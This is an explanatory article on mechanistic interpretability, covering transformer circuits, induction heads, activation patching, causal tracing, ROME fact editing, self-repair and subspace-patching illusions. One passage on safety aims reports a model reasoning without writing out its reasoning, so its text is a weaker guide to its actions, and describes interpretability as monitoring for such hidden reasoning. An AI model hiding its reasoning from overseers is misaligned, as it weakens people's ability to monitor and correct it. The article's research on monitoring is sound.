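# Finding the Mechanisms Inside Neural Networks: Activation Patching, Path Patching, Circuit Discovery and Formal Guarantees

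## What it means to explain a neural network by its mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal computation behind its behaviour. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on data. Developers choose the architecture and the training process, but nobody writes the procedure by which the finished network completes a sentence or adds two numbers. This procedure is called the mechanism, and it consists of the parts of the network that take part in a behaviour, what each part computes, and how results pass between them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an Anthropic study of very small language models, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source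 code.

Correct answers do not reveal how a network reached them. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. A person would probably add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

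Mechanistic interpretability aims to find the causal steps between a network's input and output, a more demanding goal than those of other kinds of interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) divides the other kinds into behavioural methods, which compare inputs with outputs; attributional methods, which measure how much each piece of the input contributed to an output; and concept-based methods, which search the network's internal values for ideas that people already have. Sharkey and colleagues also define "understanding" practically, as the ability to use knowledge of the mechanism to predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, so an explanation that only fits the cases already seen is not enough.

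The standard dates back to earlier work on image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied neurons in the vision network InceptionV1 that each respond to curves at a particular angle. They worked out from the weights how each neuron uses simpler curve detectors placed along the line of the curve. Using only this account, they then set all the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They argued that such claims are falsifiable because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited.

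### A transformer as a graph

The language models in this line of research are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and many thousands in a large one. This vector starts the residual stream, a running sum that the network keeps at each token position. Each layer reads from the sum and adds its result to it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the sum into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A token's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the total of the exponentials of all the logits.

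Two sorts of component do the adding. An attention head moves information from one position to another. At the current position it computes a query, and at each position up to and including that one it computes a key and a value, all by multiplying the residual stream by learned matrices. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that position receives. The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by attention, after one more matrix multiplication:

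output at position i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

Here x_j is the residual stream at position j, A_ij is the attention from i to j, W_V produces the value and W_O writes the result. Elhage and colleagues stress that the formula separates where information comes from, which the queries and keys determine, from what information moves, which W_V and W_O determine. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, a block of ordinary neurons, processes each position separately, without moving information between them. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and have been harder to explain than attention heads.

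Every component adds to the same sum, so the input to any component is the total of everything that earlier components wrote. The network can therefore be drawn naturally as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that can read its output. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers in this field commonly study. This number follows from the architecture, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, each with separate inputs for its query, key and value. There are 31,320 edges into heads and 1,171 into the MLP layers and the logits. A circuit is a subset of this graph that someone proposes as the mechanism of one behaviour.

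Attention heads and MLP layers are convenient units, but not always the most meaningful ones. A single neuron can respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so much of the later work replaces neurons with "features".

### A sentence about Mary and John

Much of the research on circuits uses prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild* and generated sentences for it from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects.

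Their main measure was the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over more than 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so at 3.56 the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, because many words other than a name can follow "gave a drink to". Anything that raises both logits by the same amount cancels out, so the difference isolates the choice between the two names. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a practical guide, gives another reason to prefer this measure. Most effects of changing a component add up in logits, whereas probability is exponential in the logits and exaggerates effects near a threshold.

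One way to solve the task is to collect the names, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. But "output the name that is not the subject of the last clause" gives the same answer on every sentence of this form, and "output the first name" also works on the example above, though it fails when the names are swapped. Since all three procedures give the same answer on that example, we can't distinguish them by testing the network on it repeatedly. New prompts can rule out some candidates, but finding out which computation the network performs requires looking inside it.

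### The induction head, step by step

The best-known small mechanism in transformers continues a repeated sequence the way it continued earlier in the text. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more probable. It needs two attention heads in different layers, and Elhage and colleagues worked out how the heads combine in a two-layer network without MLP layers.

1. In the earlier layer, a "previous-token head" attends from each token to the one before it. At the position of "sat" it adds to the residual stream a record that the preceding token was "cat".
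2. In the later layer, at the second "cat", the induction head computes a query from the current token.
3. The induction head's key at the position of "sat" comes from the record that the previous-token head left there. Query and key both encode "cat", so they match, and attention falls on "sat".
4. The induction head's value and output matrices copy the token that receives the attention, and the logit of "sat" rises.

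An induction head needs at least two attention layers because the record in step 1 has to exist before the head computes its keys. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in networks with at least two layers. They tested the account on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the heads still attended to the tokens they should if the account is right. They also checked that the combined matrices for matching and for copying had mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that the matrices strengthen a token's own signal. They call this strong evidence but not proof, since a matrix can have positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some of the tokens it is meant to copy.

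Reading weights in this way becomes much harder in bigger networks, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined an induction head by what it does on a repeated random sequence. It must show prefix matching, meaning that it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and copying, meaning that its output raises the attended token's logit. This definition is easy to apply to networks of any size, but it only describes behaviour, so it remains a hypothesis that a head meeting it carries out the four steps above.

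### Correlation and causation

Olsson and colleagues investigated whether induction heads are responsible for in-context learning, the way a language model's predictions improve as it receives more text. They measured in-context learning as the loss (the prediction error) on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. Across 34 transformers, they found that induction heads form early in training, just as in-context learning improves sharply. Something else that forms at the same time could explain this correlation. But when they altered the architecture so that induction heads could form sooner, the improvement shifted too, which is harder to explain as coincidence. Their most direct test was to remove the heads from trained networks, which greatly reduced in-context learning in small models. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and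 correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

The same gap affects probes, a popular tool. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact from a network's activations, such as whether a name has already appeared in the sentence. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but a later component may not use it. One open problem that Sharkey and colleagues list for the method is that simple probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

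A probe can read information from a part of an activation that the network doesn't use. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and b, which encode the same fact and are equal on every input in the data, but the network's output depends only on a. A probe can read the fact perfectly from b, even though changing b doesn't affect the output and changing a does. Because a and b are always equal in the data, only an intervention can show which one the network uses. The methods in this field therefore work mainly by changing activations, letting the rest of the network recompute, and measuring the result.

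### Clean and corrupted prompts, and three kinds of ablation

To get a replacement value for an intervention, researchers usually start with a matched pair of prompts, a clean one that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted one, as similar as possible, that does not. The Mary and John sentence can be corrupted in several ways. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John" and the logit difference should change sign. Hanna and colleagues change it to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves the two original names about equally likely. Wang and colleagues replace all the names with three unrelated ones. Each method removes different information, so each tests something slightly different about the network.

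Ablating a component means replacing its activation with one that lacks the information of interest. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. This is easy, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on the activation's usual average as if it were a constant. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Mean ablation substitutes the average activation over a reference set of inputs. It removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters a great deal. In sentences of the Mary and John type, one name always occurs twice, so an average over them would preserve the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three different names, all from the same template, to remove the repetition while keeping the grammar. Resampling substitutes the component's activation on another input, often the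 corrupted prompt. Each substituted value is therefore one that the network does produce, though perhaps never in combination with the other activations present.

### Measuring the damage

Logit difference needs a right answer and a chosen wrong one. Where a task offers no such pair, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole distribution over next tokens before and after the intervention:

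KL(P_clean ‖ P) = Σ_t P_clean(t) · log [ P_clean(t) / P(t) ]

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. If a network gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and an ablation makes them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms, while the logit difference falls from about 2.2 to zero. KL divergence also detects changes to tokens that the logit difference leaves out. But it doesn't distinguish improvement from harm, so an intervention that makes the right answer more likely still counts as damage.

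These measures lead to the standard test of a circuit, faithfulness. The idea is to ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour survives. In the version that Hanna and colleagues spell out, the network runs on the clean prompt, but each edge outside the circuit carries the value from the corrupted run. The input to a component v is then

Σ over edges u → v of [ i · z_u + (1 − i) · z′_u ]

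where i is 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 for any other, z_u is the output of u in the current run, and z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt. The current output z_u may already differ from its clean value, because u itself can have corrupted inputs. The score of the resulting network goes on a common scale:

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

"Clean" and "corrupted" are the full network's scores on the two prompts, averaged over many pairs. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full network on the chosen measure, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted run. The value can exceed 1 because a circuit can leave out components that work against the right answer.

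Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary and John task. With everything else ablated, the average logit difference was 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full network, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. This percentage counts a logit difference of zero as 0% performance. If the baseline were instead a corrupted prompt with a logit difference of −3.56, the same circuit score would give a faithfulness of 94%. In practice the circuit's score would also change, because the ablated values would differ. A faithfulness figure therefore means little without knowing which corrupted prompts and ablation were used.

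A faithfulness score also means little without the circuit's size, since the entire network scores 1 by definition. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges that recover at least 85% of performance. Even a small, faithful circuit only shows where the computation happens. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing the network, describing what each part does, and validating the description. Faithfulness tests whether the chosen parts suffice under a given ablation, but not whether a head labelled a "name mover" actually moves names.

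### What researchers want from mechanisms

Some of the interest in mechanisms is scientific. Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers can examine the inner workings of an artificial network far more freely than those of any brain. They add that a network that predicts protein structures better than any human-designed tool may contain knowledge that people lack and could extract.

Debugging is a more everyday aim. Elhage and colleagues found an example in one-layer networks, where a single head stores which earlier word matters separately from which word comes next. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The weights show why these errors, which look senseless from the outside, are unavoidable.

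Knowing a mechanism should also let us predict behaviour on new inputs. Wang and colleagues had concluded that GPT-2 small relies on detecting the repeated name, so they wrote prompts in which both names occur twice. One of them adds a short sentence about Mary having a good day between the trip to the store and John giving the milk. On these prompts, the network gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. In a control that mentioned John an extra time instead of Mary, the rate was 0.4%. The prediction held, although the researchers concede that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

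For safety work, the pressing aim is to detect unwanted reasoning that a model does not put into words. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written text is a weaker guide to what it is doing. Anthropic's team now prioritises this kind of monitoring, and tracing the causes of bad behaviour, over its older goal of explaining networks completely. Researchers disagree about whether that older goal is realistic.

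Assurance is the most demanding aim. Someone who relies on a network where errors have serious consequences wants to know how it behaves on inputs nobody has tried, and an average over test prompts cannot show that. In 2020, Olah and colleagues saw a possible way to provide this assurance. They wrote that if a circuit is small enough, statements about its behaviour become questions of mathematical reasoning.

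Evidence for a mechanism ranges from the effect of changing one activation to a mathematical proof. Researchers replace single activations, or the values on chosen connections, and observe how the output changes. They also search for whole circuits automatically, and test a complete explanation by making substitutions that should not affect the output if the explanation is correct. Some build networks with a known mechanism to see whether a search recovers it, and others repeat a search on new data to see whether it finds the same circuit. A few prove bounds that hold for every input in a stated domain. For deployed models, an explanation has to help someone find or fix a fault.

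## Activation patching: replacing one internal value at a time

Activation patching measures what an activation contributes to a network's output by copying it from one run into another. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that lets people without a research background try this. In its main example, a language model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The user copies the layer 20 activation at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into the same layer of the Colosseum run, and the completion changes to "Paris". The Colosseum prompt doesn't mention Paris or the tower, so the copied activation must have carried the information.

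### Three runs and a score

The standard procedure uses a clean and a corrupted prompt and runs the network three times.

1. In the clean run, the network processes the clean prompt and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the network processes the corrupted prompt and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the network processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its saved clean value. Everything that depends on this activation then recomputes.

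The result goes on the same kind of scale as faithfulness:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, and restoring a single attention head's output raises it to 1.2. The recovery is (1.2 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.7. The recovery is negative if restoring a component shifts the logit difference further away from the right answer.

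The scores of different activations need not add up to 1, so a recovery of 0.7 does not mean that the head is responsible for 70% of the effect. If the two prompts differ in one word, restoring that word's embedding turns the corrupted prompt back into the clean one, so the recovery is exactly 1. Restoring the residual stream after the last layer, at the last position, also gives exactly 1, because the logits are computed directly from it. The interesting scores come from activations between these two points and show how far the information has moved by each layer.

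Researchers usually repeat the patched run for every component of a given type and plot the scores. Heimersheim and Nanda, in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with the whole residual stream at each layer and position, then moving to smaller units such as single heads. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which applies the method to models that control robots, says the method's main drawback is the amount of computation it requires, since each layer and position needs its own run. A 48-layer model with a ten-token prompt has 480 such combinations, so a sweep over 1,000 prompts takes 480,000 patched runs. Gradient-based estimates can reduce this computation.

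### Restoring a behaviour or breaking it

Denoising copies clean values into a corrupted run to test whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour in that run. Noising copies corrupted values into a clean run to test whether the activation is necessary to keep the behaviour in that run.

Heimersheim and Nanda use a small logical example to show that these tests can disagree. Suppose heads A and B both feed a later component, which produces the right answer if either head sends the right signal. Both signals are right in the clean run and wrong in the corrupted run. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run brings back the right answer, but corrupting A alone in the clean run changes nothing, because B still supplies the right signal. If the component instead needs the right signal from both heads, restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone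 breaks the behaviour.

| How the heads combine | Denoising: restore A in the corrupted run | Noising: corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A or B is enough | Behaviour returns | No change |
| A and B are both needed | No change | Behaviour breaks |

A researcher who only denoises would therefore miss both heads in the AND case, and one who only noises would miss both in the OR case. Real networks contain both arrangements. An induction head depends on the output of another head, while backup heads can take over when the usual head fails.

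Noising and denoising give matching results when the components' contributions add up. If components A and B each add 3 to the logit difference, together raising it from −3 to 3, then restoring A alone recovers half the gap and corrupting A alone loses half of it. A large difference between the two results is therefore a sign that components interact.

Heimersheim and Nanda give another toy example, in which a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean value already includes everything the head contributed. A denoising patch at a late layer can therefore succeed without revealing most of the mechanism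 in earlier layers.

### Causal mediation and interchange interventions

Activation patching borrows from causal mediation analysis, a method used in medical statistics. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. Causal mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a sentence and a language model's prediction. They point out that a network can process a sentence both with and without a change, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

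Their subject was gender bias. After "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. If y is the ratio of "he" to "she", a component's share of the change follows from two mixed runs:

indirect effect = y("nurse" prompt, component set to its "man" value) / y("nurse" prompt) − 1

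direct effect = y("man" prompt, component held at its "nurse" value) / y("nurse" prompt) − 1

The indirect effect is a patching score. With the "man" prompt as the clean one, it measures how much denoising restores, while the total effect minus the direct effect measures how much noising removes. The two measures are equal exactly when the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Vig and colleagues found that the effects nearly did add up, which surprised them because the system is so nonlinear.

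They also found that a few components accounted for most of the effect. In a related experiment on GPT-2 small, they changed "she" to "he" in sentences about two people with different jobs and patched the attention patterns of the heads. Patching just ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them, and the first six heads their search selected were all in layers 4 and 5. The effect was not concentrated this way in an untrained copy of the network, so the concentration came from training rather than from the architecture.

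In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used swaps to test a more specific claim, that a network follows a particular algorithm. They trained BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The children are not holding plants" implies "The children are not holding flowers", but without "not", the sentence about flowers implies the one about plants. The algorithm they tested for determines how the two nouns are related and reverses the relation if the sentences contain "not".

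If one of BERT's activations stores the relation between the nouns, then swapping in its value from another example should flip the answer when that example has the opposite relation and leave it unchanged otherwise. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. They tried it on every pair of their 2,678 examples, about 7 million swaps, at the most promising of 36 locations. Within one group of 98 examples, every swap gave the answer that the algorithm predicts. They estimate that random effects would almost never produce a group of more than 20. That group is less than 4% of the dataset, however, so the result supports a match between BERT and the algorithm on only part of the task.

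### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

Patching became widely known through *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), a study of how models recall facts. The researchers used GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They gave it 1,000 factual statements with the last word removed, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" for "Seattle". They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise, with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, to the embeddings of the subject, here "The Space Needle". They then restored clean activations one place at a time, a procedure they named causal tracing.

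The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. The last layers at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, because the output comes from there. The new finding was the large effect in the middle layers at the subject's last token, before the model has processed the rest of the sentence. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

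Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network look up facts about the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. To test this, they developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites a fact by changing one weight matrix in one MLP layer. They treat the matrix W as a memory that returns a value v when it receives a key k, with v = Wk. The key k* stands for the subject, and the method searches for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer. The edited matrix is

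W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. The matrix C summarises which keys are common in Wikipedia text, and the formula uses it to disturb other memories as little as possible. On a test with 10,000 facts, ROME raised accuracy on the target statements from 22.2% to 99.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so ROME's high accuracy alone is not strong evidence for the paper's account of how the model stores facts.

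### How the corrupted prompt and the metric change the result

Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing experiment on 145 matched pairs, replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, instead of adding noise. The clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared. Across the settings they tried, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as replacement did. They don't dismiss the noise results as illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak. But they recommend replacement where possible, because noise can put the network into states that no real text produces.

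The position that seems to matter also depends on the metric. When Zhang and Nanda used replacement prompts, the summed effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens measured by probability, but only 1.22 times measured by logit difference. With noise instead of replacement prompts, the logit-difference ratio was 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect. This weakens the claim that recall happens specifically at the last subject token.

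Restoring several neighbouring MLP layers at once also sharpened the original picture. Zhang and Nanda found that patching three, five or ten layers together gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as patching each layer separately and adding up the effects. The peak for single layers was weak. The layers may compute something together that none of them computes alone, so a joint result applies to the whole group, not just the layer at its centre.

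Measuring probability can also miss components that lower the right answer's score. In the Mary and John task, a head in layer 11 of GPT-2 small does this. Zhang and Nanda's corrupted prompts had already reduced the probability of the original right name to 0.03, so restoring the head could lower it by at most 0.03. The head scored −0.022, just short of their threshold of about −0.027 for an unusual effect. They did detect the head with logit difference, which has no such floor.

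Heimersheim and Nanda warn that logit difference can also mislead. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that only damages the network can look like a recovery. In the earlier example, a patch that left the network with no preference between the two answers would move the logit difference from −3 to 0 and score 0.5. They advise checking the two answers' scores separately and comparing several metrics.

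Even with a good metric, patching only traces what differs between the two prompts. Replacing "The Colosseum is in" with the same words in Italian shows where the network represents the language, while replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre shows where it handles the landmark. Patching misses components that do the same thing on both prompts, however important they are. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in the Mary and John sentences, they missed most of the three "name mover" heads, which copy the answer to the output. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three with nearly every combination of corruption and metric.

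### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit on the basis of their tracing results. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this reasoning holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and used ROME to overwrite each fact at nine different layers in turn. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

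rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Edits did not work better at layers with strong tracing effects, as they should if tracing shows where a fact is. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

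Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. These experiments help because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which may have left little for tracing to predict. Across the experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving 41.5% unexplained, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. That maximum came from an artificial task that used the same noisy inputs as tracing.

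Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to do so. Since every layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They still think tracing correctly shows where representations carry a fact during a run, but this is a different question from where to change the weights. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly argues that activation patching finds where a signal takes effect, but that this place may only pass on or combine signals whose source in the weights is elsewhere.

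The same problem arises when researchers use a successful edit to confirm that they have found the right location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, adapted alignment training methods to find the best possible edit at a given location. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as training the whole model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour. An edit would at least have to outperform equally well-optimised edits elsewhere to support a claim about location.

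Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that tracing effects on the output is a poor guide to editing, but they found that another kind of localisation helps. They argue that output tracing tends to pick out the components that extract an answer and put it into words, so editing those components can leave the underlying fact intact. They instead looked for the earlier MLP layers that add the fact to the network's representation of the subject. For facts about athletes, these were the layers where a probe for the athlete's sport rapidly became more accurate.

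They edited such facts in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8b, with the same number of editable parameters for each method of choosing where to edit. To test whether the old facts were gone, they asked about them in multiple-choice form. They also retrained the model on half of the edited facts and checked whether the other half came back. Edits to the lookup layers held up best overall. This supports using mechanisms to guide edits, but locating those layers required finding an intermediate step of the computation, which a map of effects on the output does not provide.

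### Where a model keeps its confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, combined several patching experiments to test when a language model computes the confidence it reports in an answer. The model might compute it only when the prompt asks for it, or compute it while processing the answer and store the result. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. In their prompt, a line break follows the answer, and the request for a confidence rating comes later, ending in a colon. Later text cannot affect the activation at the line break, so if that activation holds a confidence estimate, the request did not trigger it.

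In one experiment, researchers took questions on which the model was confident and replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions. The model's stated confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the clean activation at the line break partly reversed this, most strongly at layer 25. Restoring the activation at the final colon reversed it almost completely, but only after about layer 30. This late recovery is weak evidence, because the output comes directly from that position. As a control, they restored the activation at the token just after the line break, which had no effect.

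The line-break activation might still carry the content of the answer rather than confidence in it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues swapped that activation between runs on different questions. Reported confidence fell when a confident run received the activation from an unconfident run, and rose when the swap was reversed. Both shifts were larger than the general disruption caused by swapping between runs with similar confidence.

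The researchers then used a shorter prompt and blocked attention from the final colon to earlier positions. Blocking attention to the line break changed the stated confidence in up to about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for a control position. Blocking attention to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. Together with the swaps, these results are good evidence that the model stores a confidence estimate at the line break and retrieves it later. But the recovery was only partial and the blocking effect was modest, so other routes probably contribute too, as the researchers say.

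In Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, restoring the activation at the line break again recovered confidence, but corrupting that activation in a clean run had little effect. Noising alone would therefore have missed the line break's role. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the small effect of corruption to copies of the confidence information across the written reasoning, any of which can supply it when the line break does not.

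## How a patching result can mislead

An intervention can itself change what the rest of the network does. The measured effect is then real, but it doesn't show how the network normally works.

### Later components can compensate

Wang and colleagues found this problem in the Mary and John task, where "backup" heads copy the right name once the usual name mover heads are removed. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues looked for it in a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the top token's logit directly through the unembedding matrix. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt.

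For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also break later layers that depend on it. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the top token, and later MLP layers lowered that token's score less than before. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout does not explain this compensation.

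Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text, using this definition:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in many later heads across several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

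Part of this compensation involves no backup component at all. Before unembedding, the network divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If S is the original factor and S′ the factor after ablation, a head whose output goes only to the final residual stream gives

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

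With a logit of 10, a ratio of 1.02 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling alone offsets almost two fifths of the lost effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. A small ablation effect shows that removing that one head changes the output little, but it is weak evidence that the head normally does nothing.

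### A direction that matters only when patched

Self-repair can hide components that matter. Patching only part of an activation can have the opposite fault and make an uninvolved component look important. Researchers patch parts because one component may carry many pieces of information. They choose a direction v, a vector of length 1, and change the activation only along it:

patched = target + (v · source − v · target) v

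Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching along a direction can mislead. Suppose a component's activation is always (a, 0), where a is 1 on some prompts and −1 on others. The first number distinguishes the prompts, but the output depends only on the second, which never varies. Now suppose we patch from a prompt with a = 1 into one with a = −1 along v = (1, 1)/√2.

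1. The source (1, 0) has a projection of 1/√2 on v, and the target (−1, 0) has −1/√2. The difference is √2.
2. Multiplying v by √2 gives (1, 1).
3. Adding this to the target gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second number has changed from 0 to 1, so the output changes. Patching the other way gives (0, −1), so the output follows the sign of a. These results look like proof that the network uses the direction v to pass on a, but copying the whole activation gives (1, 0), which doesn't change the output. Patching along either coordinate separately doesn't change it either.

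MLP layers have room for many such directions. Each one in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activity cannot affect the output. Makelov and colleagues examined the layer 8 MLP in the Mary and John task. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP. Makelov and colleagues looked in it for information about which name comes first, using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has a chosen effect.

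Patching along the trained direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but only by 13.5% after removing the part of the direction that the MLP layer's output weights ignore. Patching the entire MLP activation instead raised the logit difference by 8%. An even more effective direction could be found after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so finding such a direction is poor evidence that this layer learned to carry the information. A direction in the residual stream passed a similar test. Patching along it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average, and still by 127.5% after removing the part that the name mover heads' queries ignore.

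The same geometry helps explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that tracing had not picked out. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely imitated ROME edits by changing activations along one direction. These changes lost almost all their effect without the ignored part of the direction. An edit can therefore work by creating a new path through a layer that never stored the fact.

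Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that have no effect on later layers, so even a correct direction can have a part with no effect. Their counterexample is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper, with three hidden values (x, 0, x) and an output of twice the second value plus the third. The third value carries x, but removing the part of its direction (0, 0, 1) that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching x = 5 into x = 1 along this vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the intended change.

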